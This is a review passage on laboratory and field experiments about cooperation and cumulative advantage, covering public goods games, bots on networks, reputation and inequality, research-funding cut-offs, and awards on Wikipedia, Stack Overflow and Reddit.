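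*Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found the same pattern, with conditional cooperation the most common type, free riding frequent, and giving a fixed positive amount very rare. An unpaid online questionnaire with a similar classification found that 1.5% of respondents were unconditional cooperators. The ordinary cooperator in the running example is therefore unusual, and a zealot should be rarer still.

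Steady contributors are easier to find in games with several rounds. Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, searched existing data for people who contributed every time. In 35 groups of four that played six rounds, such players filled 12 of the 140 places (9%). Among 108 economics students who played ten rounds, 33% contributed something in every round when each unit returned 0.75 to its contributor, and 9% did when it returned 0.30.

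Many of these people were probably conditional cooperators who happened to be in generous groups. Their number also fell sharply when contributing became more expensive, whereas zealots would contribute regardless of the cost.

### One steady contributor in a group of four

Weber and Murnighan then studied how a steady contributor affects the rest of the group. Two of their four studies used existing data. The other two randomly assigned participants either to ordinary groups or to groups with an accomplice who contributed in every round. Under the usual payoff rule, each player received 60 units per round and could keep or contribute them. Each contribution gave all four members 40 units each, so r = 2.67.

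| Study | Participants | Rounds | Contributions by the others: with and without a steady contributor | Earnings: steady contributor, and players in groups without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data | 80 | 6 | 1.96 and 1.34 of the last 4 rounds | $7.45 and $5.93 |
| Existing data, any amount allowed | 108 | 10 | 30% and 13% of their money in the last 6 rounds | 1,683 and 1,085 tokens |
| Accomplice | 48 | 20 | 9.5 and 7.0 of the last 16 rounds | 2,315 and 2,195 units |
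| Accomplice with a stated job | 69 | 20 | 11.0 and 4.0 of the last 16 rounds | 2,633 or 2,312, depending on the job, and 1,806 units |

A steady contributor can never earn more than the others in their group. The last column shows that they can still earn more than people in groups without a steady contributor, although the difference in the third study was not statistically significant.

The first two studies cannot show that steady contributors caused the higher contributions, because it is also easier to contribute every time in a generous group. The two studies with an accomplice should settle this, but Weber and Murnighan excluded every control group in which a participant had chosen to contribute steadily. These very cooperative groups made up one of the six control groups in the third study and five of the nine in the fourth.

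Putting them back makes the effect much smaller. The average control participant then contributes in about 8.3 of the last 16 rounds in the third study and 8.9 in the fourth, compared with 9.5 and about 11.1 in groups with an accomplice. The accomplice raises contributions by roughly 14% and 25%, instead of raising them by 37% and almost tripling them. With only 14 and 20 groups, differences of this size could be due to chance. In the third study, the accomplice also no longer earns more than the average control participant.

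Even a modest effect would be more than the linear models predict for players who follow payoffs. Conditional cooperators, however, respond to what others contribute. Suppose that each of them gives 90% of what the other three members gave on average in the previous round. Four such players who start by giving everything will give only 35% after ten rounds, and their contributions keep falling. If a player who always gives everything replaces one of the four, the other three settle at 75%. If a free rider also replaces one of those three, the remaining two settle at 43%.

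Weber and Murnighan offer a related explanation, that a steady contributor makes cooperation look like the norm. Participants with an accomplice in their group reported a stronger cooperative norm in the fourth study, but the difference was not significant in the third. Participants also answered the questionnaires after the game, so they may have described the norm in a way that fitted what they had done.

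A steady contributor's effect may also depend on the status others think that person has. When the others believed that the accomplice was a PhD student, they contributed in 12.3 of the last 16 rounds, compared with 9.7 when they believed it was a part-time secretary. About half of the participants ranked the student as the most influential group member, alone or tied, while nobody ranked the secretary that high. Groups that believed the accomplice was a secretary contributed little more than the full set of control groups.

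### Programmed contributors on networks

In a group of four, everyone sees the steady contributor. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) tested whether the influence spreads further by placing 24 people at a time on networks in which everyone had five neighbours. Players had 10 points to divide in each of ten rounds. Some networks included computer players that contributed either all 10 points in every round or none.

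In 30 experiments, Suri and Watts placed four computer players so that nearly every person had exactly one as a neighbour. Computer players that contributed fully raised the average contribution on all five networks tested, and those that gave nothing lowered it. People were about as willing to follow low contributions as high ones.

In another 20 experiments, the four computer players, which contributed in full, were grouped in two pairs. Some people had two of them as neighbours, and others had none but were linked to someone who did. People with two contributed more than people with no computer neighbour, but less than people with one. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity encourages free riding. People two steps away from a computer player contributed slightly less than people in the same positions in games without computer players.

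The influence therefore stopped at direct neighbours. This is a problem for models in which each convert converts others, as zealots' followers do under weak selection. Ten rounds may be too short to show such a slow spread. The effect could also be too diluted to detect. If people match the average of their five neighbours, one neighbour who gives a point more raises their contribution by only 0.2 points, and the next person's by 0.04.

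Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, ran longer games in which players could change their links. Their main experiment had 896 participants in 56 groups of 16, with eight groups in each of seven conditions. In each of 30 rounds, players chose to pay 5 cents per neighbour, which gave every neighbour 10 cents, or to pay nothing. After each round, a few players could cut a link or form a new one. In most conditions, every participant was also linked to one bot.

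Without bots, cooperation fell from 65% to 36%. Neither bots that always cooperated nor bots that copied their human neighbour's last move noticeably changed this decline. The other bots always cooperated and also offered their human neighbour a chance to change a link.

| What the bot offered | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65% | 36% |
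| A change to a randomly chosen link | 67% | 68% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 70% | 32% |
| To cut a link to a defector | 60% | 79% |

Cutting a link to a defector makes it easier to go on cooperating, because it lowers a cooperator's costs and raises the share of neighbours who cooperate. A cooperator with three cooperating and two defecting neighbours pays 25 cents and receives 30. Without one of the defectors, the cooperator pays 20 cents and still receives 30, and 75% of the neighbours cooperate instead of 60%. Offering everyone new links to cooperators has the opposite effect, because defectors accept them too.

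The advice worked equally well when participants knew which neighbours were bots. In a second experiment with 128 people, a single bot with five links raised cooperation in a group of 16. The bot first suggested cutting links with defectors, and suggested new links with cooperators only to people who had no defecting neighbours left.

The always-cooperating players had different effects in the two projects, even though about one neighbour in five or six was a computer in both. Suri and Watts used fixed links, games that players knew would last ten rounds, and contributions of any size. Shirado and Christakis used changeable links, games whose end players did not know, and an all-or-nothing choice. It is unclear which of these differences matters. A handful of unconditional cooperators did not turn a declining population into a cooperative one by example alone in either project.

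### A month of the prisoner's dilemma

Most laboratory games end within an hour, too soon to see whether persistent cooperators give up. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, brought the same people back on 20 consecutive weekdays. Of the 113 who started, 94 finished, playing about 375 games each. Each game lasted ten rounds with one anonymous partner. In each round, two cooperators earned 5 each, two defectors earned 3 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned 7 while the cooperator earned 1.

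Since both players know which round is the last, each can gain by defecting in it. If both expect that, they can gain by defecting in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. During the first week, players did start defecting earlier from day to day. This trend stopped around day 7, and cooperation over the whole experiment stayed above 84%.

Mao and colleagues attribute this to 36 of the 94 players, whom they call resilient cooperators. In at least 80% of their games after the first week, these players were never the first to defect, although they earned less than the others on every day from the second onwards. Once a partner defected, they defected too for the rest of that game, so they were not zealots. They sustained for a month the conditional cooperation that the classification studies found to be the most common type of behaviour.

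A calculation with these payoffs, which is not from the study, shows why the other players stopped shifting their defection to earlier and earlier rounds. Suppose 40% of partners are resilient cooperators and everyone else plans to defect from a certain round onward.

| The others start defecting in round | Earnings from defecting one round before them | Earnings from waiting until round 10 |
|---|---|---|
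| 9 | 48.0 | 47.2 |
| 8 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 7 | 44.0 | 44.8 |

A player who defects earlier gets ahead of the other defectors but loses several profitable rounds with each resilient cooperator. The two effects balance at round 8, close to the average first defection at round 8.2 that Mao and colleagues observed.

They also simulated players who learn from their past partners. Without resilient cooperators, cooperation unravelled all the way to the first round. With 40% resilient cooperators, it remained stable for 4,000 games, and the minimum needed was around 10%. The linear public goods game has no such critical mass. It exists here because the players meet repeatedly and resilient cooperators punish defection within the game. They tested smaller shares of resilient cooperators only in simulations, not with people.

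Cooperation in the study was high from the start, and players could guess that they would meet the same partners again. The study also used pairs, so the result may not carry over to a common pot shared by a larger group, where a conditional cooperator cannot withhold contributions from a defector without also hurting everybody else.

### How people change their minds

Experiments have not reproduced the benefit that fixed neighbours bring to cooperators in lattice simulations. Suri and Watts ran 23 games without computer players on five networks, ranging from four separate groups, in which a player's neighbours were all linked to each other, to a random network in which almost none were. Contributions declined in much the same way on all five.

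Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the decisions of 400 people who played a prisoner's dilemma on small square lattices. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours and ten groups got new ones after each round. People changed their choices in the same way under both conditions, and they cooperated much less than the models predict.

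In 2012, Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments of this kind. In it, 625 people played about 50 rounds on a square lattice, and 604 people played nearly 60 rounds on a scale-free network, where each had between 2 and 16 neighbours. *How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation* reports their conclusion that heterogeneous networks do not favour cooperation when humans play the prisoner's dilemma. The same paper then simulated 625 players who copied their neighbours' strategies, and found that a heterogeneous network did favour cooperation in the simulation as long as players had few links.

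The experiment used only one lattice and one scale-free network, so it could have missed a small difference. It also used a two-player game in which a cooperator gave up 3 points for every cooperating neighbour, so hubs in cooperative neighbourhoods gave up the most. It did not test splitting one fixed contribution over many groups, the arrangement under which hubs helped most in simulations.

The mismatch probably arises because people respond more to what their neighbours do than to what their neighbours earn. In Shirado and Christakis's data, people were more likely to cooperate the more cooperating neighbours they had, and less likely the more neighbours they had in total. A defector at a straight border on a lattice has one cooperating neighbour out of four. It would switch if it copied success, because the cooperator earns more, but if it followed the majority of its neighbours it would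 keep defecting and the cluster of cooperators would not grow. Having many neighbours also makes hubs less likely to cooperate, at least when each link has its own cost.

*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* lists this tendency as one of several possible explanations. Others are that experiments offer too small a benefit for the cost, that initial cooperators are in the wrong places, and that people learn the advantages of free riding from each other. Too small a benefit is a serious possibility, since the models also predict that cooperation fails when r is low. But a low r cannot explain why people in Suri and Watts's games contributed more when they were next to a generous computer player, yet the increase did not spread further.

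### Who ends up with more

A network can change who profits even if it does not change how much people contribute. *The emergence of inequality in social groups* (Tsvetkova, Wagner and Mao, 2018) reanalysed 33 experiments with 96 conditions from 18 earlier studies, in which groups of 8 to 625 people played public goods games, prisoner's dilemmas or helping games. The paper measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of final earnings, which is 0 if everyone earns the same amount and 1 if one person earns everything.

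Few of the experiments were large enough to give a clear answer on their own. Tsvetkova and colleagues therefore counted how often inequality was higher under one condition than under the other, and calculated the probability of such a lopsided count if both directions were equally likely.

| Comparison | Times inequality was higher under the first condition | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
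| Clustered or random links | 8 of 9 | 2% |
| Fixed or reshuffled links | 7 of 7 | 0.8% |
| Fixed links or links people could choose | 14 of 20 | 6% |
| Punishment or no punishment | 10 of 11 | 0.6% |
| Reputation scores or none | 9 of 15 | 30% |

Adding another published study to the third row raised its count to 22 of 28, with a probability of 0.2%. The probabilities assume that the comparisons are independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Four of the nine comparisons in the first row come from Suri and Watts's experiment and share the same random-network groups, so a few unusually equal games there would push all four in the same direction. The method also does not estimate the size of the differences.

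In the experiments with punishment, the people who punished more were poorer in all 11 conditions. The data do not show whether poorer people punish more or punishing makes people poorer. Cooperators clustered together in some of the networks with high inequality. In fixed networks, defectors could also become rich by exploiting neighbours who could not leave. Inequality did not correlate with average earnings.

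The highest Gini coefficient in the collection was 0.34, lower than that for wealth in any country. Players accumulated points but could not use them to earn more. The experiments therefore show how interaction produces unequal results, but lack the feedback from past to future success that defines the Matthew effect.

### Does a good name make people richer?

Reputation scores had no consistent effect in that collection, so Tsvetkova (2021), in *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, examined nine experiments more closely. The paper measured inequality both by how far apart final earnings were and by how poorly they matched each person's record of cooperation. A group in which defectors earn less than cooperators is unequal only in the first sense.

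When the experimenters matched partners at random, reputation information made earnings more equal in seven of eight comparisons. More people cooperate when they know how others have behaved, and people who behave alike earn similar amounts. When participants chose their own partners, reputation information increased inequality in only 10 of 23 comparisons.

The one clear increase came from an experiment with an unusual control condition, in which participants did not know what their current partners had done and a cooperator lost nothing by meeting a defector. Participants therefore had little reason to drop defectors until they could identify them from reputation scores.

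Reputation usually made earnings match conduct more closely, though the evidence is weaker. It did so in 6 of 8 comparisons with random partners, which could be due to chance. With chosen partners, it did so in 12 of the 15 comparisons left after Tsvetkova excluded eight in which nearly everybody cooperated. The exclusion is reasonable, since there are few differences in conduct to reward when nearly everyone behaves the same, but the result depends on it.

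Other experiments do find cumulative advantage. Tsvetkova describes a market experiment by Frey and van de Rijt in which sellers who cooperated early gained far more than others, because buyers preferred sellers with a good record. In an experiment by Hackel and Zaki, some people received more money at random and could give more away. Others saw them as more generous and invested in them, so their initial luck became a lasting advantage.

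Wealth can attract cooperation even when players' conduct is not scored. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (Melamed, Simpson and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 1,080 participants, who cooperated more with richer partners, to keep those valuable links, and were more likely to seek them out. This resembles the wealth models, in which two rich cooperators have more to gain from each other than from anyone else. But the participants chose to favour the rich, while in the models the rules of the game set the stakes.

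### When earnings become the next stake

An experiment can test whether wealth itself leads to more wealth by letting players carry their earnings into the next round as their new endowment. In a simplified example, again with n = 5 and r = 3, everybody starts with 10 units, cooperators always contribute all they have, and defectors contribute nothing.

| Group | Cooperator's wealth after one round | After five rounds | Defector's wealth after one round | After five rounds |
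|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cooperators | 30 | 2,430 | – | – |
| Three cooperators, two defectors | 18 | 189 | 28 | 413 |

Within the mixed group, the defectors pull ahead, but they never become more than about 2.25 times as rich as the cooperators, because both draw their income from the same pot. The gap between the two groups has no such limit, and after five rounds members of the cooperative group are about six times as rich as the defectors in the mixed group. Carrying wealth over therefore rewards free riding within a group, but it also makes cooperative groups increasingly richer than mixed ones.

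Gächter and colleagues published a public goods experiment with this design in 2017. Contributions rose over the rounds, whereas they normally fall in repeated public goods games. Because endowments also grew, people did not necessarily give a rising share of what they had. Rich players can contribute more, but unlike in Perc's success-driven game, they have no larger claim on the pot. The experiment therefore tests accumulated wealth rather than a Matthew effect in how the pot is divided.

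### Rewards from other players

In the models, rewards tend to start cooperation but not sustain it. David Rand and colleagues tested rewards in a repeated public goods game in 2009. After each round, participants could spend money to reward or punish other members, whom they could recognise from one round to the next. Rewards sustained contributions as effectively as punishment did and produced higher total earnings. When both were available, rewards raised contributions and payoffs, while punishment lowered payoffs without raising contributions.

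In a meta-analysis of 187 effects from social-dilemma experiments, rewards raised cooperation by about 0.5 standard deviations and punishment raised it by about 0.7. The two effects did not differ reliably.

These results are compatible with the models' warning. Because Rand's participants kept their identities, they could expect rewards in return for rewarding others and could lose them if they did not. The experiment therefore probably met Pal and Hilbe's condition for stable rewards, that enough people know who gives them. It gives little reason to expect the same results when strangers reward each other.

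Kamei and Putterman tested reputation in a public goods game more directly, in an experiment that Tsvetkova reanalysed. The 250 participants played in pairs within sets of ten for 40 rounds and could influence whom they played with. A contribution returned 0.65 of its value to each partner in one version and 0.85 in the other, so r was 1.3 or 1.7. Depending on the condition, participants saw nothing about potential partners' past contributions, an average based on half of the earlier rounds, or an average of all of them. Participants who saw an average learned that a good record helped them find good partners, and they began to cooperate more. When r was 1.3, reputation also significantly improved the match between earnings and contributions.

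The effect of a reputation score depends on what others can do with it, and much of that effect seems to come from partner choice. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) had 156 people play repeated two-person prisoner's dilemmas within groups of six. Some participants learned only the results of their own games, while others learned the results of every game in the group. The additional information did not increase cooperation.

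### People who destroy

The joker model assumes that some people are willing to damage others. Experimenters study this by letting participants reduce another person's earnings when they have nothing to gain from it. The supplement to the meta-analysis *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* reports a 29% share of destructive decisions, based on 346 estimates. The share was 27% both in the laboratory and online, and 40% in the field. It was 34% in Europe and 18% in America.

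Estimates typically differ from the average by about 22 percentage points, and almost none of the variation between them comes from sampling error. The design of an experiment, and perhaps who takes part, therefore matters much more than any general taste for destruction. Offering participants a destructive option may also prompt some to use it.

Still, enough people appear to destroy without gain to challenge the joker model's assumption that jokers spread only if they earn more than others. Such people might account for jokers where the model cannot, but they would also end the model's cycle, because players who destroy regardless of their earnings do not disappear when cooperators come back.

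A constant share of 29% would not bring back cooperation in the running example, because it is below the 41% at which cooperators overtake defectors. In a large population, a defector would still earn 0.16 more than a cooperator.

Testing the joker cycle requires more than showing that people act destructively. It would need a public goods game with a third option, to damage the pot and give up one's share of it. Players would also need many rounds and a way to see how others are doing, so that each option could spread or decline. None of the 33 experiments that Tsvetkova and colleagues collected offered this third option. Their punishment conditions come closest, but punishers target particular people and keep their own share of the pot.

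Such an experiment would also test the step where human behaviour is most likely to differ from the model. After jokers have displaced defectors, someone has to contribute when nobody else does. In the running example this is still profitable, so a person who works out the payoffs should do it, but a conditional cooperator who sees no one else contributing would not.

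## Field experiments and records of real rewards

Prizes, grants and good reputations last for years, and people can use them to win more of the same, which most laboratory games rule out. Field data are therefore a better place to look for the Matthew effect, although the effect is harder to isolate there because people who succeed early may just be better at what they do.

### Why records cannot separate luck from talent

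Perc's review of empirical data covers signs of the Matthew effect in scientific collaboration, citations, career length, education, brain development and the use of English words. One sign is that gains are proportional to holdings (γ = 1).

Differences in talent can produce the same result. Suppose some scientists write papers that attract ten citations a year and others write papers that attract one, however often they have been cited before. After five years, the first group have 50 citations each and the second have 5. In the sixth year they gain 10 and 1, which is a fifth of what each holds. The records give γ = 1, although past success had no influence.

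Perc discusses whether the observed patterns come from chance or from optimisation, for example because people prefer partners like themselves or because one technology works better than another.

### Early success by lottery

In 2014 Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues published the results of experiments they had run on four websites. On each site they gave a small success to randomly chosen recipients and counted what other users did afterwards. Healy (2014) quotes their paper at length in *Success breeds success up to a point*.

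| Website | Sample | Random gift | Later success without the gift | Later success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new projects without funding | A donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews without ratings | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Wikipedia | 521 of the most productive 1% of editors | An editing award | Fewer awards from other editors | More awards from other editors |
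| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

The later counts exclude the gifts themselves. On Kickstarter, the share of projects that attracted any other donor rose from 39% to 70%. A lottery decided who got the gifts, so better projects cannot explain the gap. The lottery does not show why other users donated. They may have taken the first donation as a sign of quality, or they may have felt less alone in giving.

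A second Kickstarter experiment tested whether a larger start brings more success.

| Early gift | Projects that attracted other donors |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| 1% of the funding goal, from one donor | 74% |
| 4% of the funding goal, from four donors | 87% |

The first donor cut the share of projects without other funding from 68% to 26%, a factor of 2.6. Three more donors cut it only to 13%, though it would have fallen to about 1.5% if each had cut it by the same factor. The difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant, so the extra donors may have had even less effect. In *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a university press release, co-author Soong Moon Kang concludes that help need not be big or costly, because the initial boost matters most.

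Diminishing returns limit inequality, but some of the models leave them out. In Perc's success-driven game, a player's share factor rises as much the tenth time their strategy is copied as the first. The 2014 paper concludes that cumulative advantage alone may not produce the extreme inequality often attributed to it.

The petition result was the weakest of the four, with an 8% probability of arising by chance. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) therefore repeated the experiment with 400 petitions of their own, each calling for higher taxes on the rich or a similar measure in one of the 50 US states. Each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from real supporters. Most of the later signatures came from people who signed many petitions, including one who signed 321. Excluding these repeat signers, the average petition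 gained 0.47 signatures if it started with 5 and 0.81 if it started with 59.

The effect was real but tiny, since it took about 150 early signatures to bring in one more. The design also excluded some of the ways success normally spreads. None of the petitions had enough signatures to reach the site's list of popular petitions, so the early signatures could only influence people who saw the number. And because every petition started with at least five signatures, the experiment could not measure the effect of going from no support to some, which made the largest difference on Kickstarter.

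### Grant applicants on either side of the line

Applicants just above and just below a strict funding cut-off have nearly the same scores, so luck largely decides who wins. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this to study a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs €250,000 each. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

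| | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Excluding the first grant, the narrow winners had received about €40,000 more than the narrow losers after four years and €180,000 more after eight. Neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list did not differ significantly in later funding, so ability is unlikely to explain the jump at the funding cutoff.

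Part of the gap arose because losers applied less often. Based on the table, about 25% of the losers who applied for a mid-career grant won one, compared with 44% of the winners. If losers had applied as often as winners, with the same success rate, about 15% of them would have won. By this rough estimate, fewer applications explain about 5 of the 16 percentage points, and a lower success rate explains the rest.

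The early grant did not visibly improve the winners' research. Publications, citations and the h-index, which combines the two, showed no jump at the funding line. These measures are crude, and the grant may have given winners time to write better proposals. Still, the finding suggests that past success can bring in money without a matching rise in what the recipient produces for others. Similarly, success-based shares in the public goods game can move money within a group without increasing the total.

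Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the analysis with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of funded early-career applicants later won another grant, against 15% of unfunded ones. Near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap with a 9% probability of arising by chance. Most of these programmes had no strict cut-off, so the comparison is less reliable than the Dutch one, but the effect looks much smaller than 16 points.

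Traag and colleagues also modelled all applicants, using an estimate of each one's underlying quality. In this model, funded applicants were more likely to apply again within five years (36% against 29%), but earlier funding did not reliably raise their review scores. This suggests that the main cause is applicants' own decisions rather than reviewers favouring past winners. It also supports Bol and colleagues' suggestion to tell narrow losers how close they came, which would be an inexpensive remedy.

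The advantage does not always keep growing. *Early-career setback and future career impact* followed applicants to the US National Institutes of Health. Applicants who narrowly missed funding received $0.29 million less from the institutes over the first five years than those who narrowly won it, but the difference disappeared over the next five. Narrow losers who applied again had more citations than narrow winners. Traag and colleagues attribute this to selection, since unsuccessful applicants may be especially likely to try again if their work is well cited. In Britain, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that winners later raised more research income but did not differ overall in other academic outputs, although women who won improved their citations compared with women who did not win.

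### Awards for Wikipedia's busiest editors

Wikipedia resembles a public goods game more than a grant competition does, because volunteers contribute their time and everyone can read the result. Reading an article leaves just as much for the next reader, so nobody can receive a larger share of the encyclopedia, but an award gives the contributor some private recognition. Editors can also give awards for free, which avoids the second-order free-rider problem in the reward models.

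Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, tested the "barnstar", an award that any editor can post on another's page. They sampled 200 of the most productive 1% of active editors, none of whom had received a barnstar before. They gave barnstars to a random half and watched both groups for 90 days.

| | With a barnstar | Without |
|---|---|---|
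| Median article edits over 90 days, relative to the 30 days before | 2.94 | 2.21 |
| Editors who made no edits at all | 5 | 14 |
| Editors who received another barnstar from someone else | 12 | 2 |

Restivo and van de Rijt report that the award raised productivity by 60%, and later papers repeat this figure, but the medians in the original paper differ by only 33%. The period after the award was three times as long as the period before, so by these medians recipients kept up 98% of their earlier pace, while non-recipients fell to 74%. The award prevented a slowdown but did not make people work harder than before.

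The additional barnstars are direct evidence of a Matthew effect in a public good. The 12 editors who received them had not been more productive than the other recipients, and Restivo and van de Rijt conclude that prestige, not merit, attracted the extra awards. With only 12 such editors, a moderate difference in productivity could have gone unnoticed.

In a follow-up, Restivo and van de Rijt compared three groups of editors, all within the most productive 10%. Awards increased work only in the top 1%, and less active editors who received them were more likely to stop contributing. The top group appears to be the 2012 sample rather than an independent replication, since both contain 200 editors, 19 of whom made no edits afterwards. The new evidence therefore comes from the other two groups. If the pattern holds, awards widen the gap between the most committed editors and everyone else, even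 when the awards are given at random.

### Newcomers

*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) reports a more hopeful result for beginners on the German-language Wikipedia. Each month for eleven months, Gallus identified new editors who had made useful contributions and randomly chose 150 of them to receive an award called "Edelweiss with Star". A group of experienced editors backed the award, and an official page listed the recipients' pseudonyms. The full experiment covered 4,007 people.

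| Share of newcomers who were active | With the award | Without |
|---|---|---|
| In the following month | 42% | 35% |
| In the following month, counting only article edits | 36% | 32% |
| In the first quarter | 52% | 47% |
| In the second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| In the fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| In the fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

The award kept about one additional newcomer active for every 14 who received it, and the difference remained significant for a year. In the first month, 19% of recipients also joined behind-the-scenes discussions on talk pages, compared with 13% of the others. Gallus suggests that the award made newcomers feel part of the community, but the design cannot separate this from status or simple recognition. Within the first two quarters, some recipients also won higher-level awards, which experienced editors gave on merit, so the long-term difference is not the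 effect of the first award alone.

This conflicts with the follow-up on less active editors, where award recipients tended to leave earlier. The two studies covered different people and different awards, an official one from a committee and an informal one from another user. Gallus's sample is also about 20 times as large as each group in the follow-up. The larger experiment is the better guide for newcomers, but it provides little evidence about editors who have been active for years.

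Wikipedia's "thanks" button is a smaller gesture and had a smaller effect. Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab tested it on the Arabic, German, Persian and Polish editions. According to The Signpost (2020), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia editors, 334 experienced volunteers looked at edits by a randomly chosen group of editors and decided whether to thank them. Nieman Lab reports that retention rose by two percentage points, and from 11% to 13% on the Arabic edition. Thanks did not increase the time people spent editing, though researchers can only measure that time roughly.

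Recipients did not expect any of these rewards. Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2020) instead told experts in advance what they could gain by contributing to Wikipedia. Without such a promise, 45% of the experts were willing to contribute. Interest was 13% higher when the message mentioned a private benefit, such as likely citations of their own work. The mention of public acknowledgement was among the best predictors of the length and quality of contributions. Announcing rewards in advance is closer to the models, in which players know the rule before they choose.

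### Votes, visibility and a failed repetition

On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, an upvote gives the question's author reputation points and makes the question more visible. In 2022, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues added one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen questions (*Good Question!*, 2026). The median author had 15 reputation points, and one upvote added 10.

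Among the 22,856 authors in the final sample, 18.4% of those who received upvotes answered someone else's question within four weeks, compared with 16.3% of the control group. Upvotes also raised the share who asked another question from 27.1% to 28.8%. A second upvote had no further effect, which matches the diminishing returns on Kickstarter. More authors dropped out of the control group than the upvoted group, mostly because they deleted their questions, but the results held under worst-case assumptions about those who left.

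Wachs and colleagues found that the upvote's signal of approval explained most of the increase in asking, which faded by twelve weeks. The increase in answering lasted, and a substantial part of it came from visibility, because upvoted questions were more likely to get answers and people who had received help were more likely to help others. In the lattice models, a good reputation raises payoffs or attracts imitators, whereas here it brought help from strangers.

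In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), Reddit users received awards from human accounts and from bots, and most of the awards did not increase effort. An exception was an award from a human account with a moral reason attached, which increased the number of contributions (p = 0.042). With nine conditions, at least one such result would appear by chance about a third of the time.

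An earlier Reddit experiment found a positive effect with a sample three times as large and only two conditions. It used anonymous awards, while the 2026 awards came from named accounts with a message, which recipients may have read as an invitation to a private chat. The 2026 experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Either way, its result is a reason not to assume that every friendly signal has a positive effect.

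### Does contributing spread?

In the models, a reward changes a population because other players copy whoever receives it. These experiments compared recipients with people who received nothing, and none tracked whether those who saw the award began to contribute more.

Gallus's design makes this hard to test, because newcomers without an award had to be unaware of it, or they might have felt slighted. Gallus expected any spillovers to reach mainly the experienced editors who help beginners, and did not measure them. An experimenter could instead reward people in only some Wikipedia projects and observe the unrewarded editors in every project, much as Suri and Watts placed generous computer players next to some participants.

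The "thanks" experiment comes closest to showing behavior spreading from one person to another. Editors who received thanks went on to thank others 43% more often, according to Nieman Lab. But they were passing on a kindness rather than copying someone who was doing well, and the thanking spread rather than the editing itself.

The experiments also leave out destructive players. Vandals damage Wikipedia much as jokers damage a public good, though readers can often undo the damage. Gallus removed vandals from the sample before drawing lots, so the results describe people who had already shown some goodwill.
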